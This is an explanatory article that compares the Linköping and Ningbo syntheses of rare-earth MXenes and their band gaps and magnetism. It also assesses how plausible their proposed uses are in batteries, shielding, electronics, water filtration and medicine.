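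The electron microscope gives more direct evidence of the structure. The team sent a narrow beam of electrons through thin pieces of crystal, where heavy atoms scatter more electrons and so look brighter. Side views of Y₂CBr₂, Pr₂CBr₂ and Ho₂CBr₂ show bromine atoms on both faces of each metal carbide slab, as expected in an MXene. Fluorine is too light to stand out this way. The evidence for its position in Y₂CF₂ and Tm₂CF₂ comes from the X-ray fit, a measured metal-to-fluorine ratio of about 1:1, and the way the crystals vibrate. For example, the team calculated that stretching of the yttrium–fluorine bond should produce a signal at 245 cm⁻¹ (a unit of frequency) in laser light scattered from Y₂CF₂, and measured one at 254 cm⁻¹.

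The team therefore has good evidence that it made these compounds. Barsoum and Gogotsi complain that many reports of etching without hydrofluoric acid offer weak evidence, low yields or methods that don't scale easily. The Linköping work avoids the first of these problems.

All 17 products are multilayer MXenes. No image in the preprint's main text shows a separated sheet, and the university's announcement of the *Science* paper doesn't mention any. The first single sheet is more likely to come from the six new bromides, which have open gaps between their layers, than from the five new fluorides.

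The powders also react with air, so the team stored them in argon. They photographed samples after exposing them to air for up to a month. Tm₂CF₂ starts out green, gradually turns light red and seems to swell, which Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues attribute to reaction with oxygen or water. The team could still detect the compound with X-rays after a month, but this doesn't show how much was left, since X-ray peaks can persist when much of a sample has gone.

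Older MXenes have the same weakness. Barsoum and Gogotsi write that they oxidise in water and sometimes dissolve completely, and that water alone can turn them into methane and metal oxides. One group slowed this down in a vanadium MXene by exchanging the ions between its sheets, which extended its shelf life in water from a few hours to several months. Nobody has yet reported a similar treatment for the rare-earth compounds.

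### The Ningbo group got to some of them first

The Ningbo team posted its preprint on lanthanide MXenes in October 2024, almost two years before the Linköping preprint. The *Nature* version appeared a month before the Linköping preprint and three months before the *Science* paper. Zhang (2026) reports in *Precise bottom-up "editing" opens a new door for the family of two-dimensional materials* (originally in Chinese) that the project took five years.

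The Ningbo chemists had good reason to avoid etching. Earlier researchers had managed to make MAX phases containing both molybdenum and a lanthanide, but, as Fang and colleagues recount, the acid removed the lanthanide along with the aluminium and left holes in the sheets. Fang and colleagues built the sheets from layered halides instead, in two steps. They first heated a lanthanide metal with a copper halide:

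2 Er + CuCl₂ → 2 ErCl + Cu

Erbium monochloride (ErCl) consists of double planes of erbium between planes of chlorine, much like the zirconium monochloride that Corbett had studied. Erbium normally gives up three electrons, but here chlorine takes only one, so spare electrons collect between the two metal planes. In the second step, carbon from graphite takes those electrons and becomes negatively charged. The metal planes are now positive, so they attract the carbon into the holes between them:

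2 ErCl + C → Er₂CCl₂

The group tracked the reaction by shining X-rays through the mixture while heating it. ErCl formed between 230 and 670 °C. At higher temperatures, the graphite signal vanished and the spacing of the ErCl layers grew as the carbon moved in. In mixtures with two or three chlorine atoms per erbium atom, the graphite did not react, as expected if the spare electrons drive the reaction.

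Fang's team gives the general formula of its products as Ln₂CT₂, where Ln is gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium or lutetium and T is chlorine or bromine. Read literally, the formula covers 12 compounds, including Tb₂CBr₂ and Ho₂CBr₂, which Linköping counts among its 11 new ones. But the text describes the synthesis of only one bromide, Er₂CBr₂. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says the published paper covers six previously unreported lanthanide MXenes, which also suggests that the team did not make every combination. Fang's team may therefore have made two of Linköping's 11 first, but the other nine don't overlap with its work.

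Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write in the Linköping preprint that they add seven rare earths to the MXene family, but Fang and colleagues had already reported MXenes of three of these, gadolinium, terbium and holmium. Linköping's additions are therefore praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium.

The Ningbo group also overlooked earlier work. Fang and colleagues cite Corbett's 1986 paper on the scandium and yttrium chlorides but write that nobody had reported trying to make lanthanide MXenes. Lu₂CCl₂ and Gd₂CCl₂, both in the Treasure Chest, had been reported decades earlier. A database search like Linköping's would have found them.

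Theorists had also considered these materials before either group reported making them. In *Two-Dimensional Half-Metallic and Semiconducting Lanthanide-Based MXenes* (2022), Bai, Xue and colleagues calculated the properties of carbide sheets of 12 lanthanides, both bare and with fluorine or hydroxyl on their surfaces. The sheets they studied include all five fluorides that Linköping later made for the first time. Qing Huang, who leads the Ningbo work, was a co-author.

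Linköping's most surprising results are the compounds of praseodymium, neodymium and samarium. Fang and colleagues write that the lighter lanthanides, from lanthanum to europium, do not readily form MXenes. The atoms of these metals are large and tend to have many neighbours, so with carbon and a halogen they usually form three-dimensional crystals such as La₃CBr₃. Yet six of Linköping's 11 new compounds contain metals from that range. The combustion method may work because it is so brief that the layered form cools before it can rearrange, but neither group has tested this.

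### Semiconductors, with some doubt about the numbers

Unlike most MXenes, these compounds don't conduct like metals. The basic reason is that they have no electrons left over to carry current. Two rare-earth atoms give up six electrons, of which carbon takes four and the two halogen atoms take one each. In Ti₂CCl₂, the two titanium atoms have eight to give up, and the two spare electrons make it a metal. Fang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with quantum-mechanical calculations.

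Both groups measured band gaps by shining light of many wavelengths on the powder and finding the energy at which it began to absorb strongly. For Y₂CF₂, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues measured 2.09 electronvolts and calculated 1.96, while Druffel and colleagues had found 1.9 in 2019. For Tm₂CF₂, the team measured 2.07 and calculated 2.02. Silicon's gap, for comparison, is 1.12. The team also calculated the gaps of 45 compounds, combining yttrium and 14 lanthanides with each of the three halogens, and most fell between 1 and 2 electronvolts. Only the cerium compounds with chlorine and bromine came out as semimetals, which have no proper gap.

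The match between calculation and measurement is reassuring, but the Ningbo results are a reason for caution. In their 2024 preprint, Fang and colleagues reported gaps from 0.32 to 1.22 electronvolts and found them consistent with their calculations. For Gd₂CCl₂, for example, they measured 0.39 and calculated 0.38. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the version published in *Nature* gave a range of 1.26 to 1.71, entirely above the preprint's. These later figures fit Linköping's calculations much better. Whatever the reason for the change, close agreement with theory evidently did not guarantee that the first figures were right.

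The Academy also gives resistivities from 0.329 to 36.1 ohm-centimetres at room temperature. The Ti₃C₂ films that Gogotsi describes are more than 6,000 times as conductive as the best conductor in that range.

### Magnetism: mostly calculated

Many lanthanides are magnetic because they have unpaired electrons deep inside the atom, each of which acts as a tiny magnet. In a ferromagnet, such as iron, these magnets line up and give the solid a magnetic field of its own. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring ones point in opposite directions and cancel out. Heating either material above a certain temperature destroys this order.

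Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues calculated the energy of each of the 45 compounds with its atomic magnets in several arrangements, and took the lowest-energy arrangement as the natural one. The result depended mainly on the metal and hardly at all on the halogen. Yttrium, lanthanum and lutetium, which have no unpaired f electrons, gave non-magnetic compounds. Cerium, neodymium, erbium and ytterbium gave ferromagnets, and most of the rest gave antiferromagnets. If the calculations are correct, the two neodymium compounds are the only ferromagnets among the 11 new MXenes.

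The preprint's main text gives only one measured magnetic ordering temperature. J. K. Cockcroft and colleagues reported in their 1992 paper that Ho₂CF₂ becomes an antiferromagnet at 3.7 K, colder than boiling liquid helium. Linköping University's statement that rare earths can make MXenes magnetic therefore appears to rest on calculation and one old experiment. The *Science* paper has two more authors than the preprint and could contain new magnetic measurements, but the announcement doesn't mention any.

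The Ningbo group did measure magnetism, and found that at 2 K its compounds of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium stayed partly magnetised after the external field was removed, as a ferromagnet would. Fang and colleagues report that this magnetic order disappears at temperatures between 36 and 60 K (roughly −237 to −213 °C). The lutetium compound showed no such order.

These findings conflict with Linköping's. Four of the five metals in Ningbo's ferromagnets (gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium and holmium) give antiferromagnets in the Linköping calculations, whichever halogen is on the surface. Only the fifth, erbium, gives ferromagnets in both. The two groups' calculations also differ, since Fang and colleagues found a ferromagnetic arrangement for Gd₂CCl₂. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues don't discuss the conflict in their main text.

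Either the calculation or the experiment could be wrong. At 60 K, heat supplies only about 0.005 electronvolts per atom. If that is enough to destroy the magnetic order, the competing arrangements must be very close in energy, and a small change in the calculation method could reverse their ranking. In the experiment, a small amount of a ferromagnetic impurity can make a whole powder look ferromagnetic. Scattering neutrons from a purer sample could settle the question, because neutrons respond to which way each atomic magnet points. Until somebody does that, the magnetic behaviour of Linköping's 11 compounds is best treated as unknown.

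### Which others could exist?

The team also asked which of the 45 compounds should be possible to make. The usual test compares a compound's energy with the energies of the mixtures it could break up into. For Pr₂CBr₂, these are mixtures of other solids containing the same atoms. The lowest energies for every possible composition form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound on the hull has no tendency to break up. One above it would release energy by breaking up, but it may last indefinitely if its atoms can't easily rearrange. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it is slightly less stable than graphite.

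Pr₂CBr₂ lies 0.12 electronvolts per atom above the hull, and the gadolinium, terbium and holmium bromides lie 0.08, 0.09 and 0.07 above it. The team made all four, so a positive value doesn't rule a compound out. Positive values are normal for MXenes. In *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes*, Biby and Musgrave (2026) ran calculations on 1,040 single sheets and found every one above the hull. Their sheets had bare surfaces and contained none of the lanthanides, so the comparison is loose.

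The cutoff for how far above the hull a compound can be is a matter of judgement. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues allowed up to 0.2 electronvolts per atom. Biby and Musgrave describe 0.07 as the accepted limit for carbides and 0.2 for nitrides. The stricter limit would have ruled out Pr₂CBr₂, Gd₂CBr₂ and Tb₂CBr₂, all of which exist, so the looser one seems reasonable here. But it rejects almost nothing. Of the 45 compounds, 43 passed all of the team's tests. The other two, La₂CCl₂ and La₂CBr₂, failed a separate calculation of how their atoms vibrate, which indicated that the atoms would drift out of the layered arrangement if disturbed. This at least agrees with Fang and colleagues' experience that lanthanum tends to form other structures.

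The team made 17 of the 43, and the preprint calls the other 26 "hypothetical", although at least seven of them existed before it appeared. Half of the 26 are chlorides, because yttrium chloride carbide was the only chloride the team made. The Ningbo group had already made six of these chlorides, those of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium and lutetium, as well as Er₂CBr₂. Two of the six, Gd₂CCl₂ and Lu₂CCl₂, are in the preprint's own Treasure Chest. Excluding these seven compounds leaves no more than 19 to make. The chlorides of praseodymium, neodymium and samarium look the most promising, since the Linköping team has already made the fluoride and bromide of each metal.

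## What does it suggest for energy storage and communications?

Linköping University lists energy storage and telecommunications among the uses for which MXenes in general "may be suitable". The preprint by Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues reports no test of any old or new compound in a battery, a shield or an antenna. It mentions energy storage and shielding only when it introduces the MXene family, and it proposes the new compounds for transistors, solar cells and magnetic devices.

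The MXenes best known for use in batteries and antennas, above all titanium carbide, are metallic, whereas the new rare-earth carbides are semiconductors. This makes the new carbides poor candidates for shielding and antennas, and they are also too heavy to compete for storing lithium. Y₂CF₂, which the team remade but did not discover, is the most promising for energy storage. It may be useful in a battery that moves fluoride ions instead of lithium ions.

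### Lithium batteries and supercapacitors

In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions travel between the electrodes through an electrolyte, while electrons travel through the external circuit. Each ion that settles in an electrode needs an electron to balance its charge, so a good electrode has open paths for ions and also conducts electrons. A multilayer MXene does both, because ions can slide into the gaps between its sheets and the metal carbide inside each sheet conducts electrons.

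A supercapacitor holds ions on or near a surface, so it charges in seconds but stores less energy than a battery. In *Conductive two-dimensional titanium carbide 'clay' with high volumetric capacitance*, Ghidiu, Lukatskaya and colleagues (2014) rolled damp Ti₃C₂ into films with a capacitance of up to 900 farads per cubic centimetre. (A one-farad device holds one coulomb of charge for every volt applied.) One film showed no measurable loss of capacitance after 10,000 cycles. In *Ultra-high-rate pseudocapacitive energy storage in two-dimensional transition metal carbides*, Lukatskaya, Kota and colleagues (2017) made the films porous to shorten the ions' route. They report 210 farads per gram while changing the voltage by 10 volts per second, fast enough to charge the electrode in about a tenth of a second.

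Both groups used sulfuric acid as the electrolyte. The rare-earth carbides would probably break down in it, since Tm₂CF₂ changes colour and swells in ordinary air.

Lithium batteries use electrolytes without water, which would suit the new compounds better than water-based ones. The group that etched nine MAX phases in molten metal chlorides found that its Ti₃C₂ charged quickly and stored up to 205 milliampere-hours of charge per gram (mAh/g). Graphite, the usual material for the negative electrode, can hold 372 mAh/g in theory but charges more slowly. Wang and colleagues, who made Ti₂CCl₂ without a MAX phase, also reported good lithium storage, so direct synthesis does not rule out this use.

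The rare-earth compounds are at a disadvantage because they are heavy. Adding one lithium ion per formula unit would store 150 mAh/g in Ti₂CCl₂ and 103 in Y₂CCl₂, but only 53 to 59 in the six new bromides. To match graphite, a bromide would have to take up more than six lithium ions per carbon atom.

Chemists already know that lithium can enter one of these compounds, because in 1983 Corbett's group made versions of Y₂CCl₂ with alkali metals between the sheets. One formula from that work, M₀.₂YClC₀.₅, has 0.4 alkali-metal ions per Y₂CCl₂. With lithium, this would give a capacity of about 41 mAh/g, a ninth of graphite's. The group was not trying to build a battery, so the compound may be able to hold more.

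In a battery, a semiconducting MXene's poor conduction is easier to work around than its weight. Lithium iron phosphate also conducts very poorly, but manufacturers use it in electric cars by making the particles small and coating them with carbon. A battery maker could do the same with the MXene.

A simple test would be to charge and discharge Y₂CCl₂ against lithium metal a few hundred times and record the capacity, which would show whether any of this is worth pursuing. Zr₂CBr₂, another Treasure Chest compound, might be a better conductor because its zirconium atoms have two electrons per formula unit left over after bonding with carbon and bromine. It would still store only 76 mAh/g for each lithium ion inserted per formula unit.

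### Fluoride-ion batteries

In a fluoride-ion battery, negative ions move between the electrodes instead of positive ones. Many of its electrode materials exchange two or three electrons per metal atom, so the battery could in theory store a lot of energy. Fluoride also tolerates a wide voltage range of about 6 volts, according to *Exploits, advances and challenges benefiting beyond Li-ion battery technologies* (2020).

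The same review explains why nobody sells fluoride-ion batteries. The first rechargeable version had a cerium electrode, a bismuth fluoride electrode and a solid electrolyte 600 micrometres thick. At room temperature, the electrolyte's conductivity was only 10⁻⁷ siemens per centimetre. Driving a current of one milliampere per square centimetre through it would have taken about 600 volts, so the chemists ran the battery at 160 °C. Later researchers built one that works at room temperature, but fluoride can pull hydrogen out of the electrolyte and form hydrofluoric acid, and many cells lose capacity after a few cycles.

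The electrodes are also a problem. When lanthanum, cerium or magnesium metal turns into a fluoride, its atoms rearrange completely and its volume changes by about 50%. Repeated swelling of that size can crack an electrode and break its contact with the electrolyte. Researchers therefore want a material that can take in and release fluoride without this rearrangement.

#### Why yttrium carbide might work

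Yttrium carbide, Y₂C, has the right kind of structure, with no halogen atoms to take up its last two electrons. *Ferromagnetic instability of interlayer floating electrons in quasi-two-dimensional electride Y2C* (Inoshita, Hamada and Hosono, 2015) describes these electrons as collecting between the positively charged Y₂C layers. A solid in which loose electrons take the place of negative ions is called an electride.

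Fluoride ions can take over those places:

Y₂C + 2 F⁻ → Y₂CF₂ + 2 e⁻

The loose electrons leave through the circuit as the fluoride enters. *First-Principles Prediction of Electrochemical Electron–Anion Exchange* modelled this with quantum-mechanical calculations. In the model, the yttrium and carbon kept the same charges, the crystal hardly expanded, and fluoride moved quickly even at room temperature. The calculations also suggested that some electrodes of this general kind could store nearly twice as much charge per gram as those in ordinary lithium-ion batteries.

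Tojigamori, Matsui and Kanno (2024) tested Y₂C as the anode of a fluoride-ion battery in *Intercalation Reaction of Y2C as an Anode Material for Fluoride-Ion Batteries*. Tojigamori works for Toyota. The team made Y₂C by melting yttrium and carbon together in an electric arc, then ground it with a solid electrolyte (a calcium barium fluoride) and fine carbon powder. They pressed the mixture against a layer of the same electrolyte, with lead fluoride on the other side as the source of fluoride, and ran the battery at 200 °C.

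On the first full discharge, the yttrium electrode stored 565 mAh/g, which corresponds to four fluoride ions per Y₂C. Recharging recovered only 432 mAh/g and did not restore the crystal structure. The first two fluoride ions had turned Y₂C into Y₂CF₂, as predicted, but the next two destroyed the layers and left something like ordinary yttrium fluoride.

The group then stopped the discharge at 282 mAh/g, the point at which Y₂CF₂ has fully formed. This time recharging restored the Y₂C structure. Electron measurements of the electrode also showed its fluorine content rising and falling. The calculated volume change was 8%, about a sixth of that for the metals.

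This is good evidence that the reaction is reversible, but the electrode is a long way from a working product. At the test current, filling it to 282 mAh/g takes about 27 hours. The conference abstract doesn't say how many cycles it lasted. Grinding had also damaged the Y₂C before the test and turned part of it into the Y₂CF₂ structure. The heat was probably needed for the electrolyte at least as much as for the electrode, so the prediction of fast movement at room temperature is still untested.

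Poor conduction may become a problem as the battery discharges. *Semimetallic "Electride Bands" Derived from Interlayer Electrons in Quasi-Two-Dimensional Electride Y2C* (Horiba, Yukawa and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements of the energies and directions of electrons knocked out of Y₂C by light. The measurements showed that the loose electrons between the layers make Y₂C a semimetal, which conducts less well than an ordinary metal. Y₂CF₂ has lost those electrons and has a band gap of about 2 electronvolts. The electrode therefore changes from a conductor to something close to an insulator during discharge, and the added carbon powder has to carry the current.

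#### What the Linköping compounds add

The battery researchers found Y₂C without relying on its classification as an MXene. Their abstract compares it with lithium cobalt oxide, a standard battery material, and never uses the word "MXene". The bonds that make Y₂CF₂ a doubtful MXene are not a drawback in a battery, where nobody needs to separate the sheets. Fluoride sits between two layers and attracts both, which probably helps to keep the crystal together.

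The Linköping work supplies other compounds like Y₂CF₂ to try. Two carbide fluorides, Gd₂CF₂ and Ho₂CF₂, were already in the Treasure Chest, and the team made five more. If the five new ones released both fluoride ions, they would store between 153 and 182 mAh/g, well below the 282 mAh/g of Y₂CF₂, because their metals are heavier. They would be much closer by volume. Each formula unit stores the same charge, and Tm₂CF₂ fits slightly more formula units into a given space than Y₂CF₂, so it would hold about 4% more charge. Volume can matter more than weight in a car, but 4% would hardly justify using thulium, one of the scarcer rare earths.

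The combustion method may be more useful to battery researchers than the new compounds. It produces Y₂CF₂ within minutes, without an arc furnace. Because the fluoride is already in place, researchers could assemble a battery in its discharged state. The best samples were about 90% pure, so researchers would need to check whether the leftover yttrium fluoride does any harm.

The deciding test for Y₂C is how much of its 282 mAh/g capacity remains after a hundred cycles at a practical charge and discharge rate, preferably near room temperature. Its relatives need a more basic test, which is to remove the fluoride from Gd₂CF₂ or Ho₂CF₂ and see whether the layers stay intact.

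### Shielding and antennas

Electronic devices give off radio waves that can disturb other devices nearby. A conductive shield blocks these waves. The wave's electric field makes electrons in the shield move, and the moving electrons reflect most of the wave. The shield's resistance turns some of the rest into heat.

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten, so 50 dB lets through one part in 100,000. For a thin film, the shielding depends on how well the film conducts and how thick it is:

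shielding in dB = 20 log₁₀(1 + Z₀σt/2)

Here σ is the conductivity, t is the thickness, and Z₀ is a constant of nature, about 377 ohms. Doubling the conductivity has the same effect as doubling the thickness.

Titanium carbide shields very well against electromagnetic interference. Shahzad, Alhabeb and colleagues (2016), in *Electromagnetic interference shielding with 2D transition metal carbides (MXenes)*, got 92 dB from a Ti₃C₂ film 45 micrometres thick, and more than 50 dB from a 2.5-micrometre film. Factors other than conductivity also matter. Iqbal, Shahzad and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous absorption of electromagnetic waves by 2D transition metal carbonitride Ti3CNTx (MXene)*, reached 116 dB with 40 micrometres of Ti₃CN, which is still a metal but conducts less well than Ti₃C₂. They had heated the film and attributed the result to extra absorption inside it.

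An antenna also needs to conduct well, because the transmitter drives a current back and forth in it and any resistance wastes power as heat. At high frequencies the current is concentrated in a layer near the surface, whose thickness is called the skin depth. Worse conductors have a greater skin depth, and an antenna much thinner than the skin depth wastes power. *2D titanium carbide (MXene) for wireless communication* (Sarycheva, Polemi and colleagues, 2018) describes antennas made by spraying Ti₃C₂ ink for the 2.4-gigahertz band, which Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use. It reports that even an antenna about 100 nanometres thick worked, and that one 8 micrometres thick reflected less than a millionth of the incoming signal back to the transmitter. Low reflection shows that the antenna accepts the power, but not how much of it the antenna radiates.

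The table applies the formula above and the standard skin-depth formula to four materials. The conductivities of the last two come from single crystals and from the Ningbo team's samples, so real films of them would probably perform worse.

| Material | Conductivity (S/cm) | Shielding by a 1 µm film | Skin depth at 2.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 590,000 | 81 dB | 1.3 µm |
| Ti₃C₂ film, best reported by Gogotsi | 20,000 | 52 dB | 7.3 µm |
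| Zr₂PTe₂ and Hf₂PTe₂ crystals, lower figure | 12,000 | 47 dB | 9.4 µm |
| Best-conducting lanthanide MXene from Ningbo | 3 | 0.5 dB | 590 µm |

The rare-earth film would let about 89% of the power through. An antenna made of the same material would have to be more than half a millimetre thick, which defeats the purpose of printing it. The last row is based on resistivities from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the worst of the Ningbo samples conducts only a hundredth as well as the best. Nobody has published the conductivity of Linköping's 11 compounds, but they have the same electron count and similar or wider band gaps, so there is little reason to expect them to conduct better.

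A weak conductor can still absorb radio waves. Engineers sometimes put a thin resistive layer a quarter of a wavelength in front of a metal sheet to absorb a narrow band of frequencies. About 9 micrometres of the best Ningbo material would have the right resistance, but so would a coat of carbon paint, which is far cheaper and doesn't degrade in air.

Of the compounds found, the two phosphide tellurides in the third row are best suited to shielding and antennas. Both are in the Treasure Chest, conduct nearly as well as titanium carbide, and can be separated into layers with sticky tape. The Linköping team did not remake either. Zr₂CBr₂ and Zr₂NCl₂ are probably metals too, judging from their spare electrons. Any of the four would have to compete with Ti₃C₂, which manufacturers already produce by the kilogram and which contains no tellurium or hafnium.

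Chemists are also improving existing metallic MXenes. *Triphasic synthesis of MXenes with uniform and controlled halogen terminations* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a gas, a liquid and a solid together to cover MXenes evenly with one halogen, or with a chosen mixture of two or three. So even if a halogen-covered surface turns out to help in electronics, it will not be a reason to switch to rare earths.

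Researchers can easily test a candidate material for shielding or an antenna by pressing four metal contacts onto a film and measuring its resistance. If a film a few micrometres thick has a resistance above about one ohm per square (the resistance of any square patch of it), there is little point in building the antenna.

### Transistors and light detectors

A band gap is useless in an antenna, but a transistor needs one to work as a switch. Metals make bad switches because they always conduct. Fang Qian, joint first author of the Ningbo paper, told Zhang that conventional MXenes were like a sports team that could run fast and jump high but couldn't swim, with swimming standing for use in electronic devices.

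Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write that band gaps between 1 and 2 electronvolts suit transistors and solar cells. This is reasonable, since silicon's gap falls in that range, but the gap only indicates whether a material could switch off. How well it conducts when switched on depends on how fast its electrons move in a given electric field (their mobility), which neither group has reported.

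According to the calculations, the highest filled energy band is nearly flat in the compounds whose electrons must change momentum to cross the gap. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues treat this as an advantage because the change of momentum then takes almost no extra energy. But a flat band also means that holes, the vacancies left by missing electrons, move slowly. Modern chips pair transistors that carry electrons with transistors that carry holes, so a material with slow holes could probably be used only for the electron-carrying ones. The empty band above the gap comes mainly from the metal atoms and may let electrons move more freely.

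A semiconductor light detector absorbs light only if each photon carries at least the energy of the material's band gap. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so a material with a gap of 2 electronvolts needs light of 620 nanometres (orange-red) or shorter. Optical fibres mostly carry infrared light at 1,310 or 1,550 nanometres, whose photons have 0.95 and 0.80 electronvolts respectively. That light would pass through nearly all of these compounds.

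The narrowest band gap in the 2024 preprint by Fang and colleagues was small enough for a detector to work at both wavelengths, but the gaps in the published version are too large for either. The compounds may still detect visible and near-infrared light, but silicon already does this cheaply and does not need to be kept in argon.

Thickness may affect how well Gd₂CCl₂ emits light. Fang and colleagues calculated that an electron in a solid stack needs momentum from a vibrating atom as well as a photon to cross the band gap, while in a single sheet the photon is enough. Molybdenum disulfide changes in the same way, which makes its single sheets much better at emitting light. The calculated gaps, 0.38 electronvolts for the stack and 0.54 for the sheet, are now doubtful because the measured gaps shifted so much before publication, but the change in how electrons cross the gap may be real. Testing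 this requires a single sheet, which nobody has yet separated from any of the new compounds.

The most informative next step would be to peel a thin flake from one of the bromides, seal it away from air and attach three electrodes. Testing that device would give the mobility and the ratio of its on and off currents. Shining a lamp on it would show how much current it produces per watt of light and how quickly it responds.

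### Magnetic devices

Electrons carry spin, the source of their magnetism, as well as charge. Spintronics is the attempt to store and process information using both. Computer memories and hard disks already use spin, but mostly with metals. A material that was both a semiconductor and a ferromagnet could in principle combine a switch and a memory in one component. Zhang lists low-power logic, high-frequency communications, magnetic sensors and quantum computing as possible uses of the Ningbo compounds, but none of these has reached the prototype stage.

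Temperature is the obvious barrier. The magnetic order that Fang and colleagues measured disappeared by 60 K even in the best of their compounds. Liquid nitrogen, the cheap way to cool equipment, boils at 77 K, so any device would need a more expensive refrigerator. Fang and colleagues suggest that mixing metals could raise the limit, which would have to increase about fivefold to reach room temperature.

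Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues propose a spin filter, which lets through electrons with one direction of spin and blocks the others. It needs a half-metal, a material that conducts for one spin direction and has a band gap for the other. They calculate that cerium and ytterbium compounds are half-metals. But neither the Linköping nor the Ningbo team has reported making a carbide halide of cerium or ytterbium, so the proposal rests entirely on calculation. The two neodymium compounds exist, and the calculations predict that they are ferromagnets, but nobody has published a measurement of their magnetism.

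Inoshita and colleagues calculated that Y₂C's loose electrons make it a weak ferromagnet or very nearly one. Fluoride replaces those electrons, so a fluoride-ion cell might be able to switch the magnetism on and off with a voltage. This is speculation based on a calculation, and even if it worked, a weak magnet would be hard to use.

For the compounds that already exist, the useful measurement is whether a crystal's electrical resistance changes when an external magnetic field is reversed below the crystal's magnetic ordering temperature. A change shows that the magnetism affects the current, which a spintronic device requires in addition to a semiconductor that is magnetic.

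## What does it suggest for water filtration and medicine?

Linköping University names water purification and biomedicine as possible uses of MXenes in general. The preprint by Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues reports no test of any compound in water, cells or animals.

Water filtration and medicine both need a material that survives in water and releases nothing harmful into it. The rare-earth carbides the team made will probably fail, since they change even in ordinary air. The oxysulfides in the Treasure Chest look much more durable, and other researchers have used one, gadolinium oxysulfide, as an imaging agent in live rats and mice. But the oxysulfides have no open gaps between their sheets, so water can't flow through them as it does through a MXene filter.

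### What would each compound release?

Tm₂CF₂ powder seems to react with oxygen or moisture in the air. X-rays could still detect the compound after a month, but that is weak evidence that it would last in a filter or an implant. A filter sits in liquid water all the time, while a cubic metre of room air holds about ten grams of water vapour.

The preprint's main text doesn't identify what the powder turns into. If the fluorides decay as older MXenes do, into methane and a compound of the metal, the reaction might be

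M₂CF₂ + 4 H₂O → 2 M(OH)₂F + CH₄

where M is the rare earth. The solid on the right should hardly dissolve in neutral water, so most of the metal would stay put. The bromides are more worrying, because rare-earth bromides dissolve easily. Gd₂CBr₂ is 65% gadolinium by weight, and some of that could end up in the water.

Before any other experiment, researchers should run a cheap test in which they stir a weighed amount of each powder in water at body temperature for a day, filter the mixture, and measure the dissolved metal, dissolved halogen and any gas.

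The oxysulfides contain no carbon for water to turn into methane, and they are tough enough for X-ray screens. They are not inert, though. Larquet and Carenco note that sulfates resist oxidation better, which is one reason why oxysulfides are scarce in nature. Acid should also dissolve them:

Gd₂O₂S + 6 H⁺ → 2 Gd³⁺ + 2 H₂O + H₂S

Both free gadolinium and hydrogen sulfide are toxic. This matters in medicine because cells that swallow particles usually hold them in acidic compartments.

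The list also includes four thorium and uranium compounds, which are unsafe to put in drinking water or a patient. From about 1930 until the 1950s, doctors injected patients with Thorotrast, a suspension of thorium dioxide, because it showed up well on X-rays. Thorium dioxide barely dissolves, but it stayed in the liver and caused cancers decades later. A material for injection therefore has to leave the body as well as survive in water.

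### Filtering water through stacked sheets

To make a MXene filter, chemists usually disperse separated flakes in water and suck the liquid through a porous support, where the flakes settle flat. Water can then seep through the gaps between the flakes, but dissolved salts pass less easily. *MXene-Based Membranes for Selective Ion Separation* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons for this. An ion in water carries a shell of water molecules, and it must shed part of that shell to enter a narrow gap, which takes energy. The flakes are also negatively charged, so they repel negative ions, and positive ions tend to stay behind with the negative ones because the water has to remain electrically neutral. Some ions stick to the surface of the flakes on the way through. Dye molecules are easier to stop because most are much bigger than ions.

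One membrane in that review separates ions by small differences in size. Its makers dried it until the gaps were 6.7 to 6.9 ångströms wide, slightly wider than a potassium ion with its water shell (6.62) but narrower than a lead ion with its own (8.02). With a voltage applied, the membrane blocked up to 99% of the lead and let potassium pass. Lead could have passed too if the gaps had been little more than an ångström wider.

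Recent MXene membranes have different uses. In *Highly robust and efficient dye rejection enabled by rGO/MXene heterogeneous membranes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added MXene flakes to a form of graphene oxide to remove dyes. In *Vinyl Functionalization of Ti3C2Tx MXene Enables Grafting of Sulfonated Polyelectrolytes*, Rad, Aghaei and Morency worked on desalination by forward osmosis, in which a concentrated solution on the far side draws water through the membrane. They attached a charged polymer to the MXene sheets to keep the channels stable. *Vacancy-Engineered Single-Atom MXene Membranes* describes a membrane with cobalt atoms that help break down pollutants as water passes through. *The rise of MXenes* reviews the wider field.

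| Source | What the membrane removes | Litres per m² per hour per bar | Share removed | Durability reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Dyes | 401 | 99.7% | 50 cycles of stretching or bending while wet |
| *The rise of MXenes* | Dyes and ions with more than one charge | 37–800 | Over 90% | Over 120 hours |
| Rad and colleagues | Salts, including a seawater-like mixture | 0.11 | 99.2–99.99% | 13 regeneration cycles |
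| *Vacancy-Engineered Single-Atom MXene Membranes* (2026) | Pollutants | – | – | Over 130 hours, with under 3% of the cobalt lost |

The dye membrane passes about 3,500 times as much water as the desalination membrane, so a high flow rate with dyes does not predict how well a membrane will desalinate seawater. Commercial membranes for seawater reverse osmosis pass roughly one litre on the same measure, about ten times as much as the MXene desalination membrane. The running times are also short, since 130 hours is less than six days and water plant operators expect membranes to last for years. The cobalt figure also matters for safety, because whatever the membrane loses may end up in the water.

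Water causes most of the problems. *Self-supported bulk MXene electrodes for electrochemical hydrogen applications* (2025) reports that pressed MXene pellets lost the last water between their sheets only at 500 to 600 °C. Pellets that still held water let in more water and ions, then swelled, broke apart and oxidised. In titanium carbide, the surface and exposed edges react to form titanium dioxide, according to *MXene-based materials for oil–water separation*. Zeng and colleagues add that oxidation can make swelling worse, so the gaps in a damaged membrane may also change width.

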